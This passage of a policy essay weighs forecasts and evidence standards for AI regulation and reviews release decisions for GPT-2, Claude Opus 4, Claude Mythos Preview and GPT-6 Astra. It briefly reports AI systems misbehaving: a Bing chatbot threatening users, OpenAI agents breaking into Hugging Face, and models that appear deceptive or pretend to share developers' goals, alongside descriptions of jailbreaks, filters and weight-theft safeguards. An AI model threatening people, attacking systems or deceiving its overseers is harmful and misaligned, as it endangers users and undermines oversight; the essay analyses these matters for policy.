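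Scoring a single forecast doesn't help much either. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If no catastrophe occurs, a forecaster who said 1% scores 0.0001 and one who said 10% scores 0.01. Both scores are excellent, where 0 is perfect, although one forecaster's probability was ten times the other's. If a catastrophe does occur, there may be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

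Defenders of such forecasts reply that predictions about many of the steps toward a catastrophe can be checked. Cotra's horizon forecast was one such prediction, and so was AISI's mistaken expectation that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. Someone who expects a catastrophe should also expect certain abilities, incidents or failures of control by certain dates, and should lose credibility if these don't appear.

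Checking forecasts of intermediate events is a good answer to the claim that nobody can learn anything from forecasts about AI risk, but it only partly restores confidence in the estimated probabilities of catastrophe. Two people could agree on every event up to 2030 and still disagree a hundredfold about how likely those events are to end in extinction. A good record on the intermediate events therefore doesn't show how well a forecaster judges the chance of extinction.

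Another reply is that a government's decision implies a probability even if officials never state one. Suppose a programme costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent a £1 trillion catastrophe. By the formula *F*/(*F* + *M*), it is worth buying if the probability of the catastrophe is above 0.1%. Officials who reject it as too expensive are acting as if the probability were lower than that.

The reply is correct, but a decision shows only whether officials' estimate is above or below a threshold, and they might have rejected the programme because they doubted it would work. Having to decide also doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate. If serious estimates run from 0.01% to 10%, officials can't use forecasts to determine whether the true figure is above a threshold of 0.1%. If the threshold were 0.001%, they could approve the programme without deciding which forecaster was right.

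## How strong the evidence must be before acting

Governments have to decide what to do about AI while forecasts disagree and a new model can make last year's test results out of date. The earlier formula for preparing against a break-in holds only if the precaution is certain to work. Most real measures prevent only part of the harm, so a more useful rule has to account for how much harm a measure would prevent.

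### Acting now or waiting for a test

Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *H* its size in money, *r* the share of the harm that a measure would prevent, and *C* the cost of the measure. The measure is worth taking if *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*.

Suppose a programme costs $50 million and would avert a fifth of a $100 billion harm. If the harm were certain, the programme would save $20 billion, so it breaks even when the probability of the harm is 0.25% ($50 million divided by $20 billion). An official who puts the probability at 1% should approve the programme and one who puts it at 0.1% should reject it, although both think the harm very unlikely.

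Officials can also wait. Suppose a free test in a year will show for certain whether the harm is coming. Waiting leaves less time to prepare, so a programme that starts after the test averts only a tenth of the harm. Acting now is worth $20 billion × *p* minus $50 million. If officials wait, they pay the $50 million only if the test shows the harm is coming, so waiting is worth *p* × ($10 billion − $50 million).

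| Probability of harm | Value of acting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$30 million | $10 million |
| 0.3% | $10 million | $30 million |
| 0.5% | $50 million | $50 million |
| 1% | $150 million | $100 million |

Acting now is better than waiting only above about 0.5%. At 0.3%, the programme is worth its cost but worth more if it starts a year later.

This result depends on several assumptions:

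- **Lead time.** If a year's delay did not weaken the programme, waiting would always be better. If a late start made the programme useless, the threshold would fall back to 0.25%.
- **A perfect test.** If the test missed half of all real dangers but gave no false alarms, the threshold would be about 0.33%.
- **Irreversibility.** The example assumes that nobody can repair the harm later or recover the $50 million. If officials could get half the money back by cancelling after a clear test result, acting now would be better above about 0.25%.
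- **A known probability.** Everyone is supposed to agree on *p*, and in disputes about AI they don't.

The rule gives little guidance when both *p* and *C* are guesses. Suppose estimates of *p* run from 0.01% to 10%, and *C* is $50 million if officials count only the programme's budget but $5 billion if they include useful products that companies would never launch. The break-even probability then ranges from 0.25% to 25%, so people can reach opposite conclusions without any arithmetic error. *r* may even be negative, because a restriction that kept good tools from defenders could increase the harm, and then no probability would justify it. The rule still helps identify which of the four numbers people disagree about.

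### Strong evidence for policies that are hard to undo

In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They argue that the evidence of risk should meet a high standard if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy". Otherwise, they warn, major legislation may do more harm than good.

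In the meantime, they want more research on a wide range of risks, more openness from developers, and better defences. They also expect much riskier models in the near future and want an early warning system in place as soon as possible.

The best argument for Bommasani and colleagues' standard is that major laws are hard to reverse. A licensing scheme needs an agency to run it, and companies that already have licences may lobby to keep the scheme because it keeps competitors out. A mistaken law can therefore do harm for years before it is repealed. But Bommasani and colleagues don't define "highly committal" or say how much evidence is enough, so opponents could cite their standard against almost any bill.

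The same 17 researchers and three others published a follow-up in *Science* in July 2025. Its lead author, Rishi Bommasani, says in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't stop governments from acting. He suggests giving companies incentives to let outsiders test models before release, publishing the results and the test conditions, and protecting good-faith safety testers from legal action.

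Bommasani also points out that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health policy may rely on randomised trials, while economic policy accepts forecasts. For AI, a government that insisted on trials would seldom have a clear answer about current models. The laboratory trial with novices, for example, left even a doubling in doubt, and newer models were out by the time it was published. A government that accepted forecasts would have plenty of evidence, but much of it would be unreliable.

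### How a high standard can keep evidence from appearing

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before regulating can make the evidence harder to get. Companies have much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others, and a harm that has never happened leaves no records to study. Governments may wait indefinitely for evidence in companies' files if they won't require disclosure until they have that evidence.

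Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues argue that ignorance about a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner because those rules produce information.

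They propose 15 measures of this kind:

- **Public bodies and registration:** a government institute for AI, and a register of the most advanced systems.
- **Documents from developers:** basic facts about each system and its intended uses, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, monitoring reports after release, security measures, computing power used, and shutdown procedures.
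- **Accountability:** access to these documents for regulators and (with redactions) the public, power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors, labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reporting.

By Casper and colleagues' count, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place in February 2025. The United States and Britain each had only one, a government institute.

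The worked example supports the case for gathering evidence, which is most valuable when the decision is close. At a probability of 0.3%, acting now is worth $10 million and waiting for the test is worth $30 million, so a government should be willing to pay up to about $20 million for the test. At 1%, it should act now even if a test is coming, so the test is worth nothing for that decision.

Casper and colleagues expect critics to say that their 15 measures would be too burdensome, and reply that major developers have already promised to take even the most demanding ones, such as risk assessments. This is a good answer for OpenAI or Google, but a small company might struggle to pay for an independent assessment, so a size threshold would help. Casper and colleagues defend thresholds for process rules based on cost or computing power, since a mistake would only mean some unnecessary paperwork.

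Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues reply, convincingly, that this would be because the information had persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. A harder problem is that documents can be used against a company in court, so its lawyers may advise staff not to write down dangers. A legal duty to report would counter that advice, but some companies would probably comply by filing long reports that reveal little.

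### What the tobacco comparison proves

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence about AI with earlier campaigns to delay regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who in 1990 called climate science too uncertain to justify drastic action. They present these alongside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing SB 1047, and ask readers to guess who said what.

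The similarity between the quotations proves little, because an honest sceptic and a paid lobbyist would both ask for more evidence. Tobacco is also a weak precedent for acting on thin evidence. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so those who wanted to wait in 1965 were disregarding strong evidence. The ozone hole is a better precedent. Casper and colleagues quote historians who explain that scientists predicted the damage before anyone detected it, and that the prediction led people to look for it.

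As part of the comparison with tobacco, Casper and colleagues also say that five of the 2024 statement's 17 authors had business ties that it didn't disclose. They included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024, the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but they didn't name the affiliations.

The follow-up in *Science* disclosed much more, including company roles for three of the five: Fei-Fei Li at World Labs, Ion Stoica at Databricks and Anyscale, and Percy Liang at Together AI. It also listed ties that Casper and colleagues hadn't mentioned, including Sanjeev Arora's part-time job at Meta and Yejin Choi's consulting work for Nvidia. It listed no company for the other two, Joelle Pineau and Gaël Varoquaux, though their positions may have changed by then.

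The criticism of the original statement is fair, since readers of a policy proposal should know whether its authors could gain from it. But Casper and colleagues overstate the problem by calling the ties "conveniently hidden". At least one was public, since Fortune (2024) described Li as the founder of World Labs. Business ties also don't refute the argument for strong evidence. They matter most where readers must rely on the authors' judgment, as they do when the authors don't define "high".

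### Casado's test of marginal risk

Martin Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argues that governments should depart from existing rules only when they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with other computer systems. Casado is a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Fortune quotes him as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias".

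His best argument is that some law already applies to AI, because existing policies cover computer systems. Some past attempts at special rules, such as building backdoors into encryption, failed or may have weakened security. He also gives two examples of false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's early model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since released much more powerful models with, he says, little effect on security threats. Others expected deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes) to distort the 2024 US presidential election, but he knows of no meaningful example.

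But Casado defines marginal risk more narrowly than Bengio and colleagues do, as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. If AI tripled the number of successful attacks on hospitals, the extra attacks would count as marginal risk under the usual definition but perhaps not under his, because such attacks are not new. False alarms about GPT-2 are also weak evidence about models that can take over a simulated company network.

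In December 2024, Casado of a16z could reasonably say that the discussion of marginal risk consisted mostly of "research questions and hypotheticals". That description has been out of date since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The firm still wants any new AI laws to define marginal risks clearly, according to its *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*. Measuring marginal risk requires uplift trials, and developers have little reason to pay for trials that might lead to regulation of their products. Casado's position would therefore be stronger if he also supported rules requiring developers to supply the evidence.

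### Measures that help whoever is right

Arvind Narayanan signed both of Bommasani's papers, but he and Sayash Kapoor make a different case in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They reject cost-benefit calculations for AI catastrophes, partly because they consider the probabilities unreliable. They also argue that nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy restricts AI, and that there is no agreed way to weigh the harm of limiting people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

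This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to favour resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. They group resilience measures into four categories and expect three to be useful whatever happens with AI. Those three include protecting the free press, funding research on risks, hiring technical experts into government, reporting failures and helping defenders to use AI. The fourth includes releasing models openly, which would spread defensive tools and increase competition but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend it cautiously, so this part of their programme depends on their view of AI being right.

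Resilience measures that also prevent ordinary harms can be justified at a lower probability of AI harm. If the $50 million programme also prevented $40 million of ordinary computer crime, its net cost would be $10 million, and the break-even probability would fall from 0.25% to 0.05%. If it prevented $50 million of ordinary crime, it would pay for itself even if the AI harm were impossible.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan point out that when worms spread through the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, the main response was better software, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than limits on who could use computers. In biology, companies could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

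They ask for stronger justification when a government intervention has more of these features:

- It restricts people because of harms that nobody has yet demonstrated.
- It burdens companies or users who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

These criteria are more useful than "highly committal" because readers can check a proposal against them. A rule requiring incident reports, passed by a legislature, would meet the second criterion only weakly, if at all, and neither of the others. An emergency ban on open models would meet all three.

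Resilience also has weaknesses. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested too little in it, partly because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. A president can order a restriction without most of these. If governments choose resilience over restricting models but nobody pays to protect hospitals, the hospitals have neither safeguard. Some victims also cannot recover, such as people who die in a pandemic before a vaccine is ready.

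Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions delay access by only a few months, since models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. But they accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and a few months can be valuable if defenders use them to repair software. The case for a temporary restriction therefore depends on what people plan to do with the time.

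People can support preparing for AI harms without believing in superintelligence. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) calls the evidence that AI is heading towards AGI flimsy, yet he wants policy in place before harm occurs. He would prioritize the most likely harms and base policy on what present systems can do. This guards against speculation, but likelihood alone is a poor way to rank harms because it ignores their size. By the decision rule, a 1% chance of losing $100 billion deserves as much attention as a certain loss of $1 billion, if both are equally preventable.

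### Who has to prove what

When evidence is missing, the outcome depends on who has to supply it. If critics must prove that a model is dangerous, the developer can release it while they try, whereas a developer who must prove that it is safe has to wait until the proof is ready.

Wasil and colleagues want to place this burden on developers of high-risk AI, as regulators do in some other industries. The designers of a nuclear reactor, for instance, must show that they expect damage to its core less than once in 10,000 years. An AI developer would have to present evidence about its model's behavior, inner workings and training. Regulators could also examine the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans.

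The best argument for counting uncertainty about a model's dangers against its developer is that this gives the developer a reason to look for them. The developer knows more about the model than anyone else, can afford to test it and profits from releasing it. But if uncertainty counted in its favour, looking for dangers could only cause it trouble.

The break-even probability of 0.25% in the worked example is 250 times as high as Wasil and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. The two would match if the harm in the example were $25 trillion instead of $100 billion. An estimate that large may be reasonable for a severe pandemic but not for most cyberattacks, so a regulator should set the limit separately for each kind of harm.

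Testing alone can't show that a model meets such a limit, and Wasil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that research on models' internal workings couldn't yet show this either. If a regulator applied the standard strictly before that changed, it would in effect ban every model it classed as high-risk. People who want such a ban should defend it openly, including all its drawbacks, instead of presenting it as a requirement for evidence.

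### When precaution is also risky

The strong precautionary principle places the burden of proof on those who create a risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, summarises its general idea in *Precautions & nature* (2008) as avoiding steps that will create a risk of harm, and being cautious until someone has established safety. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls its strongest forms "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every option creates risks, including doing nothing.

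If a regulator lets a company release an AI model that finds software flaws, criminals may use it to break into hospitals' systems. If the regulator holds the model back, hospitals may go on using software with flaws that the model would have found. A principle that forbids any step that might cause serious harm forbids both choices, so it "bans what it simultaneously mandates", as Sunstein writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*.

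Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the principle as a way to shift the burden of proof on safety, arguing that it requires firms to research the risks of their products. Read this way, the principle doesn't contradict itself, because it applies to companies that want to sell something and not to every choice a government makes. Its instructions are clear, but they could still be wrong, because the delay still harms the hospital with unrepaired software.

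Sunstein's objection is also much stronger against some precautions than others. Holding back a useful model for years could cause serious harm, but a duty to report incidents could hardly cause harm on that scale. The objection therefore refutes the claim that precaution is always safer, but it is not a reason to reject precautions that could do little harm.

Sunstein accepts in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the precautionary principle might be seen as a plea for regulatory insurance and might draw attention to neglected problems. People insure their houses even though the premium is usually higher than the expected loss, because losing the house could ruin them. The decision rule leaves out this risk of ruin. A government may reasonably pay more than *p* × *r* × *H* to avoid a disaster from which the country couldn't recover.

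Sunstein (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, argues that weighing costs against benefits is a better basis for decisions than the precautionary principle. For AI, this requires numbers that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has. Rough ranges are often enough, though. Officials don't need an exact probability if a measure would cost little even on the highest estimate and would help even on a low estimate of the danger. They can't avoid the dispute over numbers when a measure is expensive and its benefit depends on one side's forecast being right.

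### Agreeing on a response before agreeing on the date

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a particular measure if an AI model reaches a particular capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, the capability is giving a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He calls this a tripwire. If a model reaches it, the developer may release the model only if a determined person would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't store the model this securely must neither release nor keep it.

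People who disagree about when a capability will arrive can accept the same promise. Someone who expects it next year gets a commitment to strong safeguards next year, while someone who doesn't expect it for 30 years, if ever, believes the promise will require little more than regular testing until then. Transformer describes the approach as evidence-based because no rules take effect until there is evidence. In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues propose a similar "blueprint" that matches possible future conditions, such as a specific capability or demonstrated harm, to policy responses.

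With this promise, a company that expects to reach the tripwire in two years also knows how long it has to improve its security. Karnofsky recommends leaving a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when a model is getting close to the tripwire. Suppose the tripwire is the ability to complete 40-hour hacking tasks, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguards take eight months to build. Work on the safeguards would have to start when models can do ten-hour tasks, or 2.5-hour tasks if the doubling time fell to two months.

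An if-then commitment depends on someone judging whether the "if" has occurred. In Karnofsky's ideal test, ordinary people would try to make a weapon using the model and basic equipment, and testers would compare them with a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers have to rely on laboratory trials with harmless materials and on biology quizzes. Neither shows for certain whether a model has reached the tripwire.

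People who agree on all the test results could still disagree about the wording, such as whether a "substantial chance" of success means 10% or 50%. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, lists conditions people might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. It argues that models have now "done or nearly-done" all of them and that companies should therefore pause development. If a model has only nearly met a condition, a supporter of a pause could say that it was met and a company could say that it wasn't, even if they agree on how the model behaved.

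If-then commitments therefore only postpone the argument over the burden of proof. When test results are unclear, someone still has to decide whether to treat the tripwire as crossed. If the developer decides, it has a financial reason to say no. An outside judge would be better, but only with access to the model and enough expertise to test it properly. The commitment should name the judge, the test and the default when results are unclear, because agreeing on them will be much harder once a valuable product is waiting for release.

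### Matching the evidence to the measure

A government should have more evidence before adopting a measure that costs more or is harder to undo.

| Measure | Cost | How easy it is to undo | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports, model registration, whistleblower protection | Low | Easy | A plausible way that serious harm could occur |
| Software repairs, backups, screening of DNA orders | Low to moderate | The money is spent, but other benefits remain | A real threat, with or without AI |
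| Independent tests before release | Moderate, with some delay | Easy | Success on easier tasks related to the harm |
| Temporary limits on one model | High for the developer and its customers | Fairly easy, if the limits have an end date | Test results that can't rule out a dangerous ability |
| Licences or bans for a whole class of models | Very high | Hard | Measured marginal risk, and good reason to think cheaper measures would fail |

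The ranking is approximate. Independent tests would be expensive for a small developer, and temporary limits can become permanent if nobody specifies what result would end them.

Even an inexpensive measure has to work to be justified. A $5 million reporting scheme that averted only 0.01% of a $100 billion harm would save $10 million if the harm were otherwise certain, so it would break even only if the harm had a 50% probability. Supporters of a measure should therefore give evidence for their estimates of *r* as well as *p*. If the measure is mainly meant to collect information, they should say which decision that information could change.

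Developers' choices can also be irreversible. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't recall them the way a government can repeal a reporting rule. Open release has benefits, including the competition and shared defensive tools that Narayanan and Kapoor value. But a developer that first offers the model through its own servers for a few months can withdraw it if someone discovers a serious danger, and can still publish the weights later. For a model near a tripwire, the burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to publish the weights, even if critics have to make the case for restricting other forms of release.

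## What AI companies did when the evidence was incomplete

OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to decide how to release a model before they knew how dangerous it was. Four of these decisions have good public records, one from 2019 and three from 2025 and 2026.

### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and flood social media with abuse, but had little evidence about how likely this was. In OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admit that the company was unsure how to describe the risk of cheaper disinformation.

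OpenAI first published only the smallest of GPT-2's four versions. In May 2019 it adopted a "staged release", publishing larger versions at intervals while it and four partner institutions studied them. One partner, Cornell University, asked people how credible they found GPT-2's output.

| Size (number of weights) | Released in 2019 | Credibility (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | Not reported |
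| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI gave the small increase from 6.72 to 6.91 as one reason to release the largest version. The increase from the May version was more than four times as large, so the choice of baseline made the largest version look safer to release.

The nine-month delay had drawbacks. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quotes Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated GPT-2. He argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting text they had generated. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

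Some researchers called the decision a publicity stunt. Others were milder. Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that OpenAI was creating one.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but not writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues believe press coverage of GPT-2 prompted much of this discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have interested some of the people the company was worried about. They concluded that unskilled attackers were a less immediate threat than they had thought, but they couldn't see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

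Some of the research supported the original fear. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on the detector alone. If 100 of every 10,000 articles were synthetic and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the genuine ones, it would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 genuine ones.

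Casado's description of GPT-2 as a false alarm is therefore fair about the immediate danger. The lack of misuse doesn't show that the delay prevented anything, since other groups could build the same model and OpenAI thought the model's text was still too unreliable to be very useful to attackers. But a temporary delay was a modest response to a danger nobody could yet measure.

A staged release also works only while the developer can control who has access to the model. Before publishing the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in 2022, Stability AI offered the model through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

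### How a threshold turns a test result into a safeguard

OpenAI had no written rule for GPT-2. In 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic adopted policies built around capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer requires stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) is the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

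Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic's staff give the model related but safer tasks, ask outside experts to probe it and then judge how close it is to the threshold. Under the policy in force in 2025, the stronger safeguards applied if a model reached the threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was far enough below.

Anthropic originally named the tests in advance. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it stopped doing so in October 2024 because fixed tests might miss new risks or lead to warnings too early. That concern is reasonable when models improve quickly, but the change also means that outsiders can no longer compare a result with a pass mark that Anthropic chose before it knew the score.

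Anthropic judges its own models. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, make the final decision. Under the 2026 version of the policy, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

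### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without knowing whether it had reached the weapons threshold. The model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks, including acquiring a virus. Some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tested, and in Anthropic's own trial, novices had done notably better with the model's help.

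Anthropic released the model on schedule but switched on its next level of safeguards, called ASL-3:

- **Filters.** Separate AI models read requests and answers as they appear and block a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons.
- **Searches for jailbreaks.** A jailbreak is a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders who find one that works reliably across many questions.
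- **Protection of the weights.** Anthropic uses more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data can leave its secure computers. At 10 megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy a one-terabyte file, which gives staff time to notice.

Anthropic focused its safeguards on preventing long, repeated help, because its experts thought a would-be attacker would benefit mostly from that. The safeguards are not meant to hide single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

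The filters need extra computing power, which Anthropic called moderate, and they sometimes block legitimate questions. Vetted organisations can get exemptions. Anthropic also said it might remove the safeguards if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that these tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. The laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and newer models were out before the trial ended.

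The precaution was still sensible because its drawbacks were small compared with the harm it might prevent, Anthropic could reverse it, and the company gained practice with safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Anthropic says some other companies have since adopted similar filters.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. It said the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company feared that attackers would use such a model before software makers could repair the flaws.

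Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first, and committed $100 million in usage credits. It also published a 244-page account of the model's abilities and risks, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

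Sceptics accused Anthropic's supporters of repeating its most striking figures without the details. In one test, Anthropic asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Mythos Preview fully succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 1% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. But the test imitated Firefox without some of its important defences, and Mythos Preview nearly always used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate fell to 4.4%.

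The 72% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many different flaws the model could exploit. It is still worrying, since an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. The large gap between the models is also evidence of progress, because Opus 4.6 apparently faced the same weakened browser.

Critics also cited an independent analysis in which much smaller, freely available models found many of the same flaws. This weakens Anthropic's claim less if the smaller models were given only short pieces of suspect code, because recognising a flaw there is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A fair comparison would give every model the same complete programs and count false alarms as well as discoveries.

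Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and announcing an impressive model before it was ready to sell might attract investors. ABI Research's *Anthropic Announces Limited Access Alliance, Project Glasswing* adds that the company was short of computing power, which would have been another reason to limit access.

Anthropic's defenders replied that firms selling software to businesses don't usually advertise its dangers or publish long documents about its faults. They have a point, since the 4.4% figure that critics cite against Anthropic comes from the company's own tests, but publishing the full results doesn't justify leading with the most flattering one.

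AISI's tests on The Last Ones support the general claim that the model was very good at hacking. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project.

The 10,000 figure is weaker evidence than AISI's tests because Anthropic reported it about its own product. Readers can't tell from the total how many flaws were real and new, or how many the partners would have found with older tools. The maintainers of the affected programs could answer much of this by publishing how many reports they confirmed and rejected, and how many flaws they fixed.

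### GPT-6 Astra

Four months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- It finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and develops working attacks on them, without human intervention.
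- It devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High, the level below. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by expanding its tests of Astra, slowing the model's development and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI applied these measures before release because a model can cause damage during training and testing, as the company had just learned when its agents attacked Hugging Face. It had also paused new model training for two weeks after the attack, according to Fortune (2026).

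On 1 September, after 25 days of further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The finding changed the safeguards but didn't stop the release, which came two days later. Most users got a version with protections against harmful hacking, and OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber tools for a limited group.

OpenAI described the threshold more loosely in September than in August. "Without human intervention" became "without a person guiding each step", and "critical systems" became "well-protected systems". The September wording may only be a plainer summary for the public, but it could cover a model that still needs a person to choose the target and check the work. Anyone disputing the rating would therefore need to know which wording OpenAI had applied.

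Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work by mistaking it for misuse, even when the work has nothing to do with security. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the suspicious action. For businesses that connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

Astra's later success on Zero Energy supports OpenAI's view that the model was a large step forward in hacking.

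Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview entirely from the public, so it gave up more customers but didn't need its filters to recognise every harmful request. OpenAI sold Astra widely and limited what people could do with it. More people benefited, but public safety depended more on the safeguards working.

### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. But Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

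Version 3.0 removed the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone, such as keeping the ASL-3 safeguards, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could double the pace of AI progress seen between 2018 and 2024:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
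- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Both situations may be rare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a clear lead would be unusual. The second promise doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, there would be only about a 33% chance that all five did.

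It would also be hard to tell when a model was highly capable. For example, METR estimated that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was between 1.3 and 3 times. That range is too wide to show whether the pace had doubled, even if METR had used the same years for comparison.

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe. Less careful companies would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic also argues that one company can't meet the strictest security standards by itself, citing a RAND report that calls protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

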